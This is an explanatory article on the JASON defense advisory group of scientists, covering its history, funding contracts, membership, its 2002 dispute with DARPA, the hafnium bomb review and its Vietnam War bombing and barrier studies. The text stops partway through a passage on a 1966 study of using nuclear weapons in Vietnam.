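# The JASON scientists and the independence of scientific advice to US defense agencies

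## What is JASON and how does it work?

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, most of them university professors, who have advised the US Department of Defense and other federal agencies since 1960. The members, who call themselves Jasons, spend part of each summer studying technical questions for these agencies, such as how long the plutonium in a nuclear weapon lasts or whether North Korea could build centrifuges to enrich uranium. Many of the questions are secret. The agency that commissions a study, called its sponsor, pays for the work and owns the report, but it has no say in who joins JASON, because the group picks its own members.

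JASON's history is a long test of whether a client can pay for advice and own it, yet leave it independent. Independence here means freedom from the client in the choice of members, the choice of questions, control of the findings, and the security of funding. JASON has always chosen its own members, but it nearly closed in 2002 and 2019, each time because a Pentagon office withdrew its contract.

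### Origins

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many in Washington concluded that American military science had fallen behind. By then, most of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb were back at their universities and no longer young. In 1958 the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern ran a summer program on military problems, Project 137. The program led to a proposal for a permanent defense laboratory, but neither Wheeler nor Marvin "Murph" Goldberger, a participant, would agree to run it. In December 1959 Goldberger and four colleagues met at Los Alamos and settled instead on an annual summer study whose members would keep their university posts.

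Around 20 atomic physicists, mostly theorists, met the next month, according to *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) by Ann Finkbeiner, a science writer who also wrote a book-length history of the group. The Pentagon had called the effort Project Sunrise. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, a 2019 article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts that Mildred Goldberger, Murph's wife, found that name bland and proposed Jason, after the Greek hero who led the Argonauts to the Golden Fleece. The capital letters don't stand for anything, though people at the Pentagon have joked that they mean "July August September October November."

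JASON has always relied on a larger organization for its administration. The first was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works for the Pentagon. SRI, a research institute in California, took over in the early 1970s, and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit based in Virginia, held the contract by 2002. MITRE's main business is running federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. The government finances these privately run centers and bars them from ordinary commercial competition, so that an agency can show them sensitive plans without helping a future bidder. The Air Force pays MITRE to run one of them, the National Security Engineering Center, under a contract worth more than $5 billion in total, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award The MITRE Corp*. MITRE also handles the paperwork for JASON, which is a small group of part-time consultants and not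 an FFRDC.

### From question to report

A study begins when an agency wants an outside answer to a technical question. Finkbeiner reports that the Jasons take only questions that are well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and that they have no patience for "standing around admiring the problem." They work from equations and scientific first principles and do not address policy. When sponsors have asked for help understanding insurgents and terrorists, the Jasons have replied that they cannot usefully do social science.

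Much of the early work goes into defining the question. "We work with the sponsor to find the right study," the biochemist Gerald Joyce told Finkbeiner shortly before he became head of the group in 2011. At a spring meeting, the Jasons and the agencies refine the year's questions into ones the Jasons can answer in a few weeks. MITRE writes a formal proposal for each question, and the agency commits its money.

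The summer study follows in La Jolla, a seaside district of San Diego, and lasts six weeks, according to Finkbeiner. For many years the Jasons have met in one building on the campus of General Atomics, a nuclear and defense company. According to *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a list the government drew up for firms bidding to run the program, about 40 Jasons are in residence, two or three to an office. They need at least two 40-seat rooms for secret briefings, a larger room for intelligence matters, and preferably somewhere to eat within five miles that can accommodate their "unscheduled working hours." The building is in full use from May through August and on standby for the rest of the year. The government could not choose the town because JASON's charter fixes the location, and officials understood that a move would need a vote of the members.

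Every Jason holds a top-secret security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and which permits access to material at that level of secrecy. Two further kinds of material need special handling: Restricted Data, which concerns the design of nuclear weapons, and Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods and may be read only in specially secured rooms. Clearances make the Jasons useful on questions that most professors could never see, but they also make each member dependent on the government's permission.

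Officials from the sponsor brief the Jasons, who then read, calculate and argue. They occasionally do experiments, though they declined to give Finkbeiner examples. Over several weeks they write a draft, which colleagues criticize before it leaves the group. This internal review matters more than it would in a university department, because the Jasons cannot send a secret report to a journal's reviewers. The final report goes to the sponsor after the summer, and many of those now public are dated between September and the following January.

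The Jasons sometimes find during a summer study that they can't answer the sponsor's question as posed. In the early 2000s a sponsor asked how to change the sound pulses of naval sonar so that whales would stop beaching themselves after exercises. The Jasons reported in 2004 that this was "at present an impossible task," because nobody yet knew how the sonar was harming the animals. A 2020 study of large satellite constellations went more smoothly. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy asked how thousands of new satellites would affect astronomy, particularly the Vera Rubin Observatory, a large telescope in Chile. JASON delivered a short letter report dated September 10 and a full one dated November. Both studies appear in *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a public list compiled by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group.

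JASON works mainly in the summer, but it also meets at other times of the year. MITRE's duties include at least four meetings a year, and the FAS list contains evidence of a winter study in 1996 and a two-day fall meeting in November 2011.

### One contract for every agency

JASON's survival has depended on how money reaches it, mainly through an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. This umbrella agreement names the contractor, sets the terms and caps the total value, but does not itself buy any studies. To buy one, an agency places a task order under the agreement, in effect a small contract for one piece of work.

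An unnamed official explained the arrangement to Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for FAS, when the contract ran into trouble. As Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, quotes the official, the Office of the Secretary of Defense held a five-year IDIQ contract with MITRE, and any government agency could commission a JASON study by opening another task order on it. (The official added that the reality was "slightly more complicated.")

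One contract could cover studies for several parts of the government. In 2016, the Defense Department asked JASON to assess research in artificial intelligence, the Department of Agriculture asked about new ways to evaluate crop production, and the Census Bureau asked how it might conduct the 2030 count. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, asked about a planned X-ray source for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Navy's reactor program asked JASON to check a new fuel. JASON numbered the five reports in a single series, as tasks 3, 6, 9, 11 and 13 of that year.

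The Department of Agriculture needed only a task order and the money to pay for it to commission a JASON study, because a Pentagon office's umbrella contract with MITRE already covered the physicists and a building in San Diego. But this arrangement left Agriculture, the Census Bureau and the NNSA dependent on an office that answered to none of them. When that office let the contract lapse in 2019, agencies could no longer order studies through it, even if they had the money.

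The overhead has its own task order. Someone has to arrange travel, keep the books, guard the documents and maintain the secure rooms however many studies there are that year. Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, a letter from a Pentagon contracting officer to MITRE, distinguishes this "program management" order from the order for a study. In March 2026 the Pentagon placed such an order for a year of support, worth up to $7.0 million, according to *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of federal contracts.

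That order falls under an umbrella contract that MITRE won in February 2021 as the only bidder. When the Pentagon looked for a successor in May 2026, with the contract due to expire on August 27, it proposed to consider only FFRDCs and their university counterparts, University Affiliated Research Centers. It cited "the need for unbiased research" in the notice, which HigherGov lists as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The restriction keeps commercial firms with products to sell from administering JASON, but it doesn't limit the Pentagon's own power over the contract.

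### Members, pay and cost

Nobody publishes a roster of JASON's members, and published counts disagree. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) put the membership at about 50. Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons for her book, which Aftergood's review, *The Secret History of the JASONs* (2006), called "roughly half of the membership", implying a total of about 70. Five years later, Finkbeiner wrote of 30 to 40. In 2019, POGO counted about 40, while WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* gave about 60. The Pentagon's notice of May 2026 put the number at approximately 70. The low figures probably cover only those working in a given year and the high ones all members, since Jasons can stay on as senior advisers for as long as they like, and some skip a summer or come only for certain studies.

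JASON's mix of fields has changed more than its size. The founders were physicists who worked on missile defense and nuclear test detection, almost entirely for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. In the 1970s JASON gained new sponsors, including the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA and the Navy, and after some acrimony it began to admit people from other disciplines. By the end of the 1980s it had oceanographers, computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers. Biologists followed in the 1990s, as worry about biological weapons grew, and JASON ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half of the members were physicists, and one in ten was a woman.

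Finkbeiner reported that Jasons were paid $850 a day in 2004 and judged that they could make ten times as much consulting for industry. Six full weeks at that rate paid about $25,500, a comfortable sum for a professor but poor compensation for a summer away from lab, research group and family. Attendance was the group's biggest challenge when she wrote. The Jasons called it the "sticking coefficient," a physics term for the share of particles that stay on a surface after hitting it.

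JASON costs the government little. POGO's figures for 2019 are about $7 million and 12 to 15 reports a year, or roughly half a million dollars a report, including overhead. Contract records support the total. MITRE received $34.4 million for the contract that ran from 2014 to 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, or just under $7 million a year. Spending has since risen to close to $9 million a year, based on HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, which shows $46.0 million committed under the 2021 contract in a little over five years. In March 2026 the Pentagon had to raise that contract's original ceiling of $47 million.

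Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were secret. FAS says about half of the reports are unclassified. Outsiders therefore judge JASON on a sample of its work that may be unrepresentative.

### What the studies have produced

The best-known invention to come out of a summer study is the laser guide star. Turbulence in the air blurs the view through a telescope. A flexible mirror can correct the blur if there is a bright star near the target to measure the distortion, but usually there is none. In 1982 the physicist William Happer, then working on a JASON study, proposed creating an artificial star by using a laser tuned to the yellow light of sodium to light up a thin layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers overhead. The military wanted sharper views of satellites and kept the idea secret until 1991. Large observatories now use it routinely.

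JASON's studies for the Navy helped develop ocean acoustic tomography, which maps ocean temperatures by timing sounds that travel through the water. In April 1979, JASON completed an early report on carbon dioxide and climate that estimated how much a large rise in the gas would warm the ground at each latitude.

Sponsors have often valued JASON more for identifying ideas that won't work. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving the group an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. For example, the Jasons reviewed an Army program to develop a rail gun, which uses electric current to fire projectiles. They found that the gun would outrange conventional artillery but that making it small enough for a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office ended the program. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department,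 paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb," which its promoters said would be the size of a hand grenade and as powerful as a small atomic bomb. The Jasons found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the program. Zimmerman estimated that this saved at least tens of millions of dollars.

Zimmerman had commissioned that review himself, and most testimony to JASON's value likewise comes from satisfied sponsors or Jasons. Members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars, but this is hard to check because the group keeps no formal record of what became of its advice.

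## What has kept JASON's advice independent?

A client that pays for advice can influence it by choosing the advisers, choosing the questions, controlling the findings or withdrawing the money. JASON has had the most freedom from its sponsors in choosing its members. It negotiates its questions with the sponsors and writes its findings without them, but then hands over the report. It has almost no control over its funding. Its independence therefore depends partly on outside support, such as university salaries and, in 2002, a second Pentagon office that was willing to pay when the first was not.

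### Members

A steering committee decides who joins JASON, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in a directory of archives. Jasons told a newspaper reporter in 2002 that candidates needed significant research accomplishments, a tenured post at a research university and the willingness to give up much of each summer (Puzzanghera, 2002, *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*). The government could not appoint members, but it could keep a candidate out by denying the security clearance that membership required.

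An official who appoints advisers can usually decline to reappoint them, which gives those who want to stay a reason to soften their criticism of the official's favorite program. JASON's members choose new members themselves, and only the group's own management can ask someone to leave. FAS made a related point in December 2020, saying that no administration can skew JASON's studies by appointing its political allies, as it said the Trump administration had done with the Defense Business Board, whose members the Pentagon chooses.

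The tenure requirement also protects independence, because a tenured professor will keep drawing a university salary if JASON closes. A member who angers a sponsor risks losing a summer's consulting fees and some interesting work, but not a livelihood. As a group, members can therefore refuse a sponsor's demand even when refusing may put JASON out of business.

### Questions

John S. Foster, who ran Pentagon research from 1965 to 1973, described the choice of questions from the client's side in a telephone interview with the historian Finn Aaserud (1991), in *John S. Foster*. Each fall JASON's chairman would come to his office and ask what the group should think about. Foster tried to work out which problems he would need answers to by the following September, when the summer's reports came in. Over the winter he added his suggestions to a list that was always longer than the Jasons could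 handle. He could state preferences, but he recalled that the ideas other people brought in were, if anything, better than his. (He also warned that his memory of the process might be distorted.)

By 2011 JASON's questions came from many more sponsors. Finkbeiner counted five to ten a year, and more requests than JASON could accept, so it could turn some down. But the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies accounted for about 60 percent of the questions. Gerald Joyce, the incoming head, planned to sum up each member's expertise in keywords and ask the regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. The plan is sensible for a group that depends on repeat business, but it also gives those sponsors some influence over JASON's expertise, and so perhaps over whom it recruits next.

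Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON a question unless they really want the answer. They meant it as praise, but they were also describing a gap in JASON's independence, because an official who doesn't want the answer can choose not to ask. JASON can propose a study, but it needs an agency to pay for it and give it access to the files. The main protection is that another agency may want the answer.

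### Findings

Sponsors do not write or edit the draft. Other Jasons, who have spent the same weeks on related problems, critique it, and the physicist Roy Schwitters told Physics Today in 2002 that this was "not like a review committee." The Jasons' security clearances matter as much as their talent. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do most secret research, and no journal reviews it, so their mistakes can last a long time. Outsiders with clearances can examine the measurements themselves instead of relying on what the program's managers choose to release.

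JASON delivers its reports privately, which makes it easier to be frank. Sponsors explained this to Finkbeiner with a hypothetical agency director who wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board hesitates to condemn it and recommends further research. The director suspects that the board is being polite and asks JASON. If JASON's assessment is negative, the director can end the program without public embarrassment, and so has less to fear from asking. But because the sponsor owns the report, the director can also shelve it.

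### Money

Having several sponsors protects JASON from any one client that dislikes a report, but not from the office that holds the main contract. In 2001 that office was DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA paid about $1.5 million a year, nearly half of JASON's budget, and also passed the other agencies' money to JASON.

### The 2002 break with DARPA

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a Jason since 1965, wrote in *The Jasons* (2006), a review of Finkbeiner's book, that new heads of DARPA had often resented JASON's independence and then come to value its work. Tony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001, went further than his predecessors. Late that year the agency chose three people and insisted that JASON admit them. Jasons would not name the three, but one Jason told Puzzanghera that they were two Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet-related company and one from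 a computer firm, and an engineer from the Washington area.

The Jasons discussed the three candidates and concluded that none met the group's standards. DARPA pointed out that it funded JASON, that other sponsors' money also passed through it, and that JASON would lose both if it rejected the candidates. JASON rejected them anyway, and DARPA canceled the contract early in 2002.

DARPA never publicly confirmed making this demand. Tether declined to comment, and his spokeswoman, Jan Walker, would not discuss the three candidates. She said that JASON had been very valuable during the Cold War, on problems such as detecting submarines, but technology had since moved toward computing and the Jasons "chose not to lose their physics orientation." Schwitters called this "nonsense" in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist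 and a Jason, told Puzzanghera that nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates in fields other than physics and that the group had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001.

Block's figures address only part of the complaint. Physicists are still the majority, and ten biology reports don't help an agency that wants advice on computing. But DARPA's remedy didn't fit its complaint. If it needed more computer scientists, it could have asked JASON to recruit some and let the group choose them. Instead it demanded three particular people, two of whom were executives in the industry it wanted advice about.

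Several Jasons saw the demand as an attempt to gain some control over their agenda. Congressional staff told Physics Today that it was widely seen as political, and Puzzanghera noted that JASON's findings on missile defense and nuclear testing conflicted with the Bush administration's positions. Neither article cites an official or a document connecting those findings to the demand, so the motive remains uncertain.

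The quarrel stemmed from a disagreement about what JASON was. As FAS (2002) observed that March, it is normal for an agency to tell a contractor which skills it needs, but not to dictate who sits on a panel that will review the agency's work. JASON was legally a contractor, and DARPA treated it as one, but it functioned as a reviewer, and the Jasons saw themselves that way.

The group then had to find a new sponsor before the summer. Its chairman, the Caltech physicist Steven Koonin, said the loss of money was already delaying studies, some of them relevant to counterterrorism, only months after the September 11 attacks. On March 26 Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to senior members of the House committees that oversee and fund the Pentagon. He argued that letting the Pentagon choose JASON's members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's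 advice," and he asked for a decision by April 1 so that the spring meeting could go ahead. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) includes the full letter. John Marburger, who directed the White House science office under the same president as Tether, also spoke up for the group.

Calls and emails went up the Pentagon hierarchy. Finkbeiner reports that the Office of the Secretary of Defense sent a note to the research office just above DARPA, asking it to "see if it makes sense to retain them." The research office decided that it did, and on May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract running until the end of the year. The Jasons met in La Jolla in mid-June as usual. Physics Today reported that they had about 15 studies to work on, beginning with aerospace and fuel cells for the new sponsor. DARPA's three candidates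 did not become members.

Finkbeiner concluded that a government wanting trustworthy advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you," and in 2011 she judged that JASON's position now seemed secure. But JASON survived its break with DARPA only because a more senior office became its sponsor. Holding the contract gave that office the same power to end JASON's work that DARPA had used, and it used that power in 2019.

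### A closed club

A group that chooses its own members can easily keep choosing people like its current members. JASON began with only male physicists. Its first woman, the astrophysicist Claire Max, joined in the early 1980s, some two decades after the founding, according to UC Santa Cruz Magazine's *Claire Max Laser Focused* (2021). Puzzanghera put the share of women at about 10 percent in 2002 and attributed the all-male beginnings to the era and to the male dominance of physics. Those reasons explain the all-male membership in 1960 better than they explain why the share of women was no higher in 2011, after JASON had opened up to other fields.

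The members may also think alike. Panofsky believed that most Jasons, like most academics, were "for arms control at heart." An official who wanted new warheads could reasonably wonder whether such a group would judge them fairly. Panofsky answered that the military knows the Jasons' outlook and values their objectivity anyway. Koonin offered a more useful defense when he told Puzzanghera, "We still write reports that have equations in them." A weapons designer who suspects bias can check an equation more easily than a shared sense of how much uncertainty is tolerable, which a group with more varied politics might judge better. Critics on the left worried instead that the Jasons were too close to the military. Science for the People, a movement of radical scientists, recorded a protest during the Vietnam War at which some 300 people denounced five Jasons as war criminals.

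JASON could admit more kinds of people without letting sponsors choose them, but the tenure rule makes this harder. DARPA's complaint had some merit here, because the rule excludes engineers and programmers who have spent their careers in companies, and they hold much of the expertise in computing. JASON's caution also had some merit, since relaxing the rule would bring in people whose salaries come from firms that sell, or might like to sell, to the Pentagon.

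Academic members can have outside interests as well. The published entry standards do not forbid consulting for industry or other defense work. Some of these ties are public. Max helped develop the laser guide star for astronomy at Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories whose programs JASON reviews. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, served on a JASON panel in 1999. Scientists often know enough to be useful because of such connections, and colleagues who are aware of them can object while a report is in draft. But JASON publishes no roster, so outsiders cannot look for conflicts of interest themselves and have to trust the group to police its own members.

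### The hafnium bomb

Garwin's panel examined the hafnium bomb. The case is small but unusually well documented because the study's sponsor, Peter Zimmerman, wrote about it. He was then the State Department's science adviser for arms control. The bomb was to use a form of hafnium whose nuclei hold extra energy and normally release it slowly as gamma rays, with a half-life of 31 years. In January 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays from a secondhand dental machine had sped up the release. Enthusiasts argued that a bomb based on this effect would not count as a nuclear weapon, so test-ban treaties would not cover it.

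Zimmerman thought the physics impossible but wanted to be sure. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, he recalls thinking of the American admiral who dismissed Enrico Fermi in 1939 when Fermi came to talk about uranium explosives. He found what he calls a "token payment" in the State Department's research budget; the $20,000 price comes from his 2019 letter to the Washington Post, as reported by POGO. He asked JASON whether Collins had shown faster decay, by what mechanism, and whether anyone could produce enough of the hafnium, or a working trigger, within 20 years. The answer to all his questions, he writes, was "no."

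Other accounts support most of this, but *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (Physics Today, 2004) reports a slightly softer verdict on the experiment than Zimmerman does. The review panel, led by Koonin, called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and suggested a definitive test at a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. The panel was more certain that a bomb would fail. Even if one nucleus could set off the next, the hafnium would fly apart before releasing much of its energy, and the explosion was "guaranteed to fizzle."

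The journalist Sharon Weinberger (2004), in *Scary Things Come in Small Packages*, reported two weaknesses in the review. It lasted only one day, and Collins never spoke to the panel. The second criticism is less serious because, according to Physics Today, two of his co-authors did. The review cost a small fraction of what an average JASON report costs, which is consistent with a single day's work.

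The panel turned out to be right. Scientists from three national laboratories ran the synchrotron test at Argonne, near Chicago, with X-rays about 100,000 times as intense as those from the dental machine. In 2001 they reported no effect. Collins objected that aluminum in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered. The scientists rebuilt the target without the aluminum, repeated the test in 2002 and again found no effect.

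The effort grew after the JASON report, which Zimmerman had expected, "rather naively" in his later words, to end the matter. At the end of 2002 DARPA, which had by then parted with JASON, set up a panel to plan large-scale production of the hafnium, and it budgeted $30 million for the work over 2004 and 2005. Congress took five years after JASON's review to kill the program, although Zimmerman wrote in his 2019 letter that it did so soon afterward. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* records that in 2004 the House and Senate armed services committees recommended against the $4 million that DARPA wanted for the next year. The House committee cited the failed attempts to repeat Collins's result and did not mention JASON. Zimmerman gives much of the credit to Weinberger's article, the cover story of the Washington Post's magazine that March.

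JASON's review probably contributed, since its panel had called for the kind of experiment that later persuaded the committee. But Zimmerman's claim that the review saved tens of millions of dollars is hard to support. DARPA had already cut its two-year budget roughly in half by the spring of 2004, so the savings reach that size only if they include the production plants the government might otherwise have built.

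### Independent, correct and influential

FAS wrote in 2020 that JASON's expertise and independence "does not guarantee that they will be right or effective." In the hafnium case, the advice was independent and correct, but it had little influence for five years.

Independence also wasn't necessary for getting the right answer. In 2002 a senior Pentagon official asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, which relies on Pentagon funding, to look at the same question. Its analysts read hundreds of papers, far more than a one-day review could cover, and concluded that Collins's 1999 article "was flawed and should not have passed peer review." Independence makes an adviser less likely to shade an unwelcome answer, but the adviser still has to study the evidence, and a dependent adviser with an honest client may do just as well.

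It can also be hard to tell afterward whether advice was correct. In 1997 JASON questioned whether the government could map the human genome by its 2005 deadline. The project then sped up greatly, Puzzanghera reported, and the scientists finished in 2003. Either the Jasons were too pessimistic, or their warning helped speed up the project.

JASON's influence depends heavily on who commissioned the review. Gibbons (2007), in *Imaginary Weapons*, a review of Weinberger's book on the affair by a former White House science adviser, says that JASON dismissed the hafnium idea as not remotely feasible and that this "still didn't stop the proponents." The proponents could ignore the review because the State Department had commissioned it, while DARPA ran the program. Zimmerman could ask an awkward question about another agency's project, but he had no power to act on the answer. JASON's rail gun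 review had more effect because it went to the office that could cancel the program.

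## What did JASON do during the Vietnam War?

In 1966 the Jasons had about the best client they could hope for in Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, who wanted to know whether his own department's bombing of North Vietnam was working. They told him that it was failing, and he believed them. Their advice restrained McNamara, but President Lyndon Johnson still expanded the bombing the next year, and the Pentagon turned the alternative that the Jasons had designed into a new way of attacking supply routes in Laos.

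### The bombing assessment

In March 1965 American aircraft began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The United States wanted to cut the flow of soldiers and supplies to communist forces in South Vietnam, and to do enough damage that the leaders in Hanoi would give up the war.

It is unclear who first proposed a scientific review. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, the volume on bombing in the Defense Department's secret history of the war, four Harvard and MIT professors offered to spend the summer on technical problems of the war, though the idea may have started inside the Pentagon. Seymour Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, remembered the Jasons themselves approaching McNamara because the "seemingly endless bombing" troubled them. Deitchman worked on the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then administered JASON, and wrote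 his account almost 40 years later.

McNamara shaped the study's agenda. In April he told John McNaughton, the assistant secretary overseeing it, that the scientists should examine a "fence" across the enemy's trails, along with night-vision equipment, defoliation and other techniques. The institute ran the work through JASON, but 20 of the 67 people who eventually took part were institute staff. The study began in June with ten days of secret briefings in Wellesley, Massachusetts.

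The scientists reported at the end of August 1966 that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the South at its current level. North Vietnam lived mainly by subsistence farming and had little industry worth destroying. Its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and the forces in the South needed so few supplies from outside that a small fraction of the country's roads, railways and waterways could carry them. Intelligence analysts put the bombing damage up to mid-July 1966 at about $86 million, while Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 alone came to between $250 million and $400 million. The scientists doubted that heavier bombing or mining the harbors would do much good, because neither would change these conditions.

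They were just as doubtful about breaking Hanoi's will. Historians and social scientists, they wrote, had documented that a direct attack on a society tends to strengthen support for its government. (This part of the 1966 argument depended on social science, which JASON later said it could not usefully do.) They also criticized how officials judged the campaign. Planners counted destroyed bridges and trucks and separately followed the war in the South. They had no method for connecting the two, so there was no firm basis for deciding whether "any feasible level of effort" would achieve the objectives.

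The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered such criticism in their own report that October. They argued that the war was a single conflict and that nobody could properly judge the air campaign apart from the ground fighting it supported. This argument resembles the scientists' complaint about separate bookkeeping, but the Chiefs concluded that the bombing was essential.

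Most of the intelligence evidence favored the scientists. According to the *Intelligence Memorandum* in the State Department's published records, the number of people infiltrating the South roughly tripled in 1966 despite the bombing. George Carver of the CIA agreed that the campaign had not cut off essential supplies, but he thought bombing could make a real difference if it closed Haiphong's port and kept the railways to China cut.

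McNaughton had already given McNamara the report's main finding that spring, in a paper arguing that bombing could not reduce Hanoi's support below what the forces in the South needed. The scientists added credibility, because they had helped build many of the country's advanced weapons and nobody associated them with the professors who were protesting against the war. Their report also arrived just after strikes on North Vietnam's oil depots had disappointed McNamara. The Pentagon Papers judged its influence on him "powerful and perhaps decisive." In October he advised Johnson to stop increasing the bombing, which had reached about 12,000 attack flights a month, and to consider halting it to start negotiations.

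McNaughton took the news less well. Deitchman recalled that when the scientists told McNaughton the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether his strategy was working, he responded as if they had failed to prove that it was.

McNamara then lost the argument in public when he defended limits on the bombing before a Senate subcommittee in August 1967 and the senators sided with the generals. According to the next volume of the history, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, Johnson then approved most of the 57 targets that the Chiefs had recommended but he had been withholding. On September 10, American aircraft struck the port of Cam Pha, which McNamara had specifically advised against attacking.

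Many of the same scientists studied the question again that fall and reached a harsher conclusion in December. The bombing had now done more than $370 million in damage, but North Vietnam's allies had supplied about $1.6 billion in economic and military aid since it began. The group compared nine strategies, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes, and was "unable to devise a bombing campaign" that would reduce the flow of soldiers. Paul Warnke, who had taken over McNaughton's job, sent parts back to have errors of logic removed before he passed the study to McNamara in January 1968.

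The Pentagon's historians counted this study as part of the "analytical groundwork" for Johnson's decision to curtail the bombing that March. Its influence is hard to estimate because McNamara was leaving office, the CIA had recently reached similar conclusions, and the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, had since changed the politics of the war.

### The barrier

The scientists did not want to condemn the bombing without offering an alternative, and McNamara had already suggested a barrier. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had proposed it in January 1966 to stop infiltration and so allow the bombing to end. McNaughton reworked the proposal, and McNamara passed it to the summer study.

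The scientists designed a barrier that aircraft would lay and monitor. One part, against people on foot, would cover about 100 by 20 kilometers along the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams and into Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines called Gravel, and possibly "button bomblets" the size of an aspirin, which would make a loud noise underfoot without injuring anyone wearing shoes. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's listening buoys, would pick up the explosions. Patrol planes would monitor the sensors around the clock and call in strike aircraft to drop cluster bombs and more mines. Other planes would then reseed the area. A second part, covering about 100 by 40 kilometers, would have a sensor every mile or so along the roads to detect trucks.

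Each month the system would use 20 million Gravel mines, perhaps 25 million button bomblets, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors, whose batteries lasted two weeks. It would also need 500 strike flights a month and 68 patrol planes. The scientists estimated the cost at about $800 million a year, most of it for mines and cluster bombs.

The scientists did not promise that the barrier would work. They thought the North Vietnamese would learn to sweep the mines, shelter from the bombs and fool the sensors, perhaps luring aircraft into ambushes. The North Vietnamese might also go around the barrier by sea or through Cambodia. The scientists expected a continuing "battle of the barrier," with new mines and sensors replacing those the enemy had learned to defeat. Even a complete success would take time to detect, because enemy forces in the South had stored supplies.

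On September 6 McNamara flew to Massachusetts to discuss the barrier's design. Deitchman recalled that the scientists told McNamara it had about a one in twenty chance of success, and that he decided to risk it. The next month McNamara wrote to Johnson that the barrier might fall short at first, but that he believed it could "be made effective in time." If Deitchman remembered correctly, McNamara sent the president the design without the odds the scientists had given him. Deitchman cautioned that memories fade and get distorted, but the scientists' written warnings were also much gloomier than McNamara's memo.

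The military disliked the project. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called a barrier impracticable, and the Joint Chiefs worried that it would take money from their existing programs. McNamara went ahead and put an Army general, Alfred Starbird, in charge. His version added a ground section of fences, wire and troops in the east, and he estimated the total cost at about $1 billion. By November 1967 the press was reporting $3 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Seven Years of McNamara* (1967).

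According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, the section of the program in Vietnam was code-named Dye Marker and the one in Laos Muscle Shoals, while Igloo White was the name for the technology and eventually the whole program. The system went into operation in late 1967, mainly against trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of supply routes through Laos. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes how aircraft dropped the sensors and other aircraft circled overhead to relay their signals to a surveillance center. Officers in the Air Force's own wartime review, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, called the program "exceedingly costly and complex."

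The Marines also used the sensors to defend their base at Khe Sanh, near the demilitarized zone, which North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. The base's artillery officer had visited the summer study two years earlier and already understood the scheme. Deitchman recalled that the officer used the sensors to locate the attackers and direct fire onto them. Deitchman believed that this did much to end the siege. The air campaign against trucks in southern Laos continued until 1972, the end date in the title of the official history, Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005).

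The scientists had proposed the barrier as a substitute for escalating the air war in the North, but the Pentagon built it while that air war was still growing. The scientists cannot blame all the consequences on misuse, because their own plan included the mines, the cluster bombs and the round-the-clock air strikes.

### The nuclear study

Four scientists who worked with JASON that summer studied the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, a question that does not appear among McNamara's instructions. In the spring of 1966 one of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the enemy guessing. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that the remark appalled all four and prompted the study. Deitchman, too, had often heard officers say that "a few nukes"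 would close the mountain passes into Laos for good.

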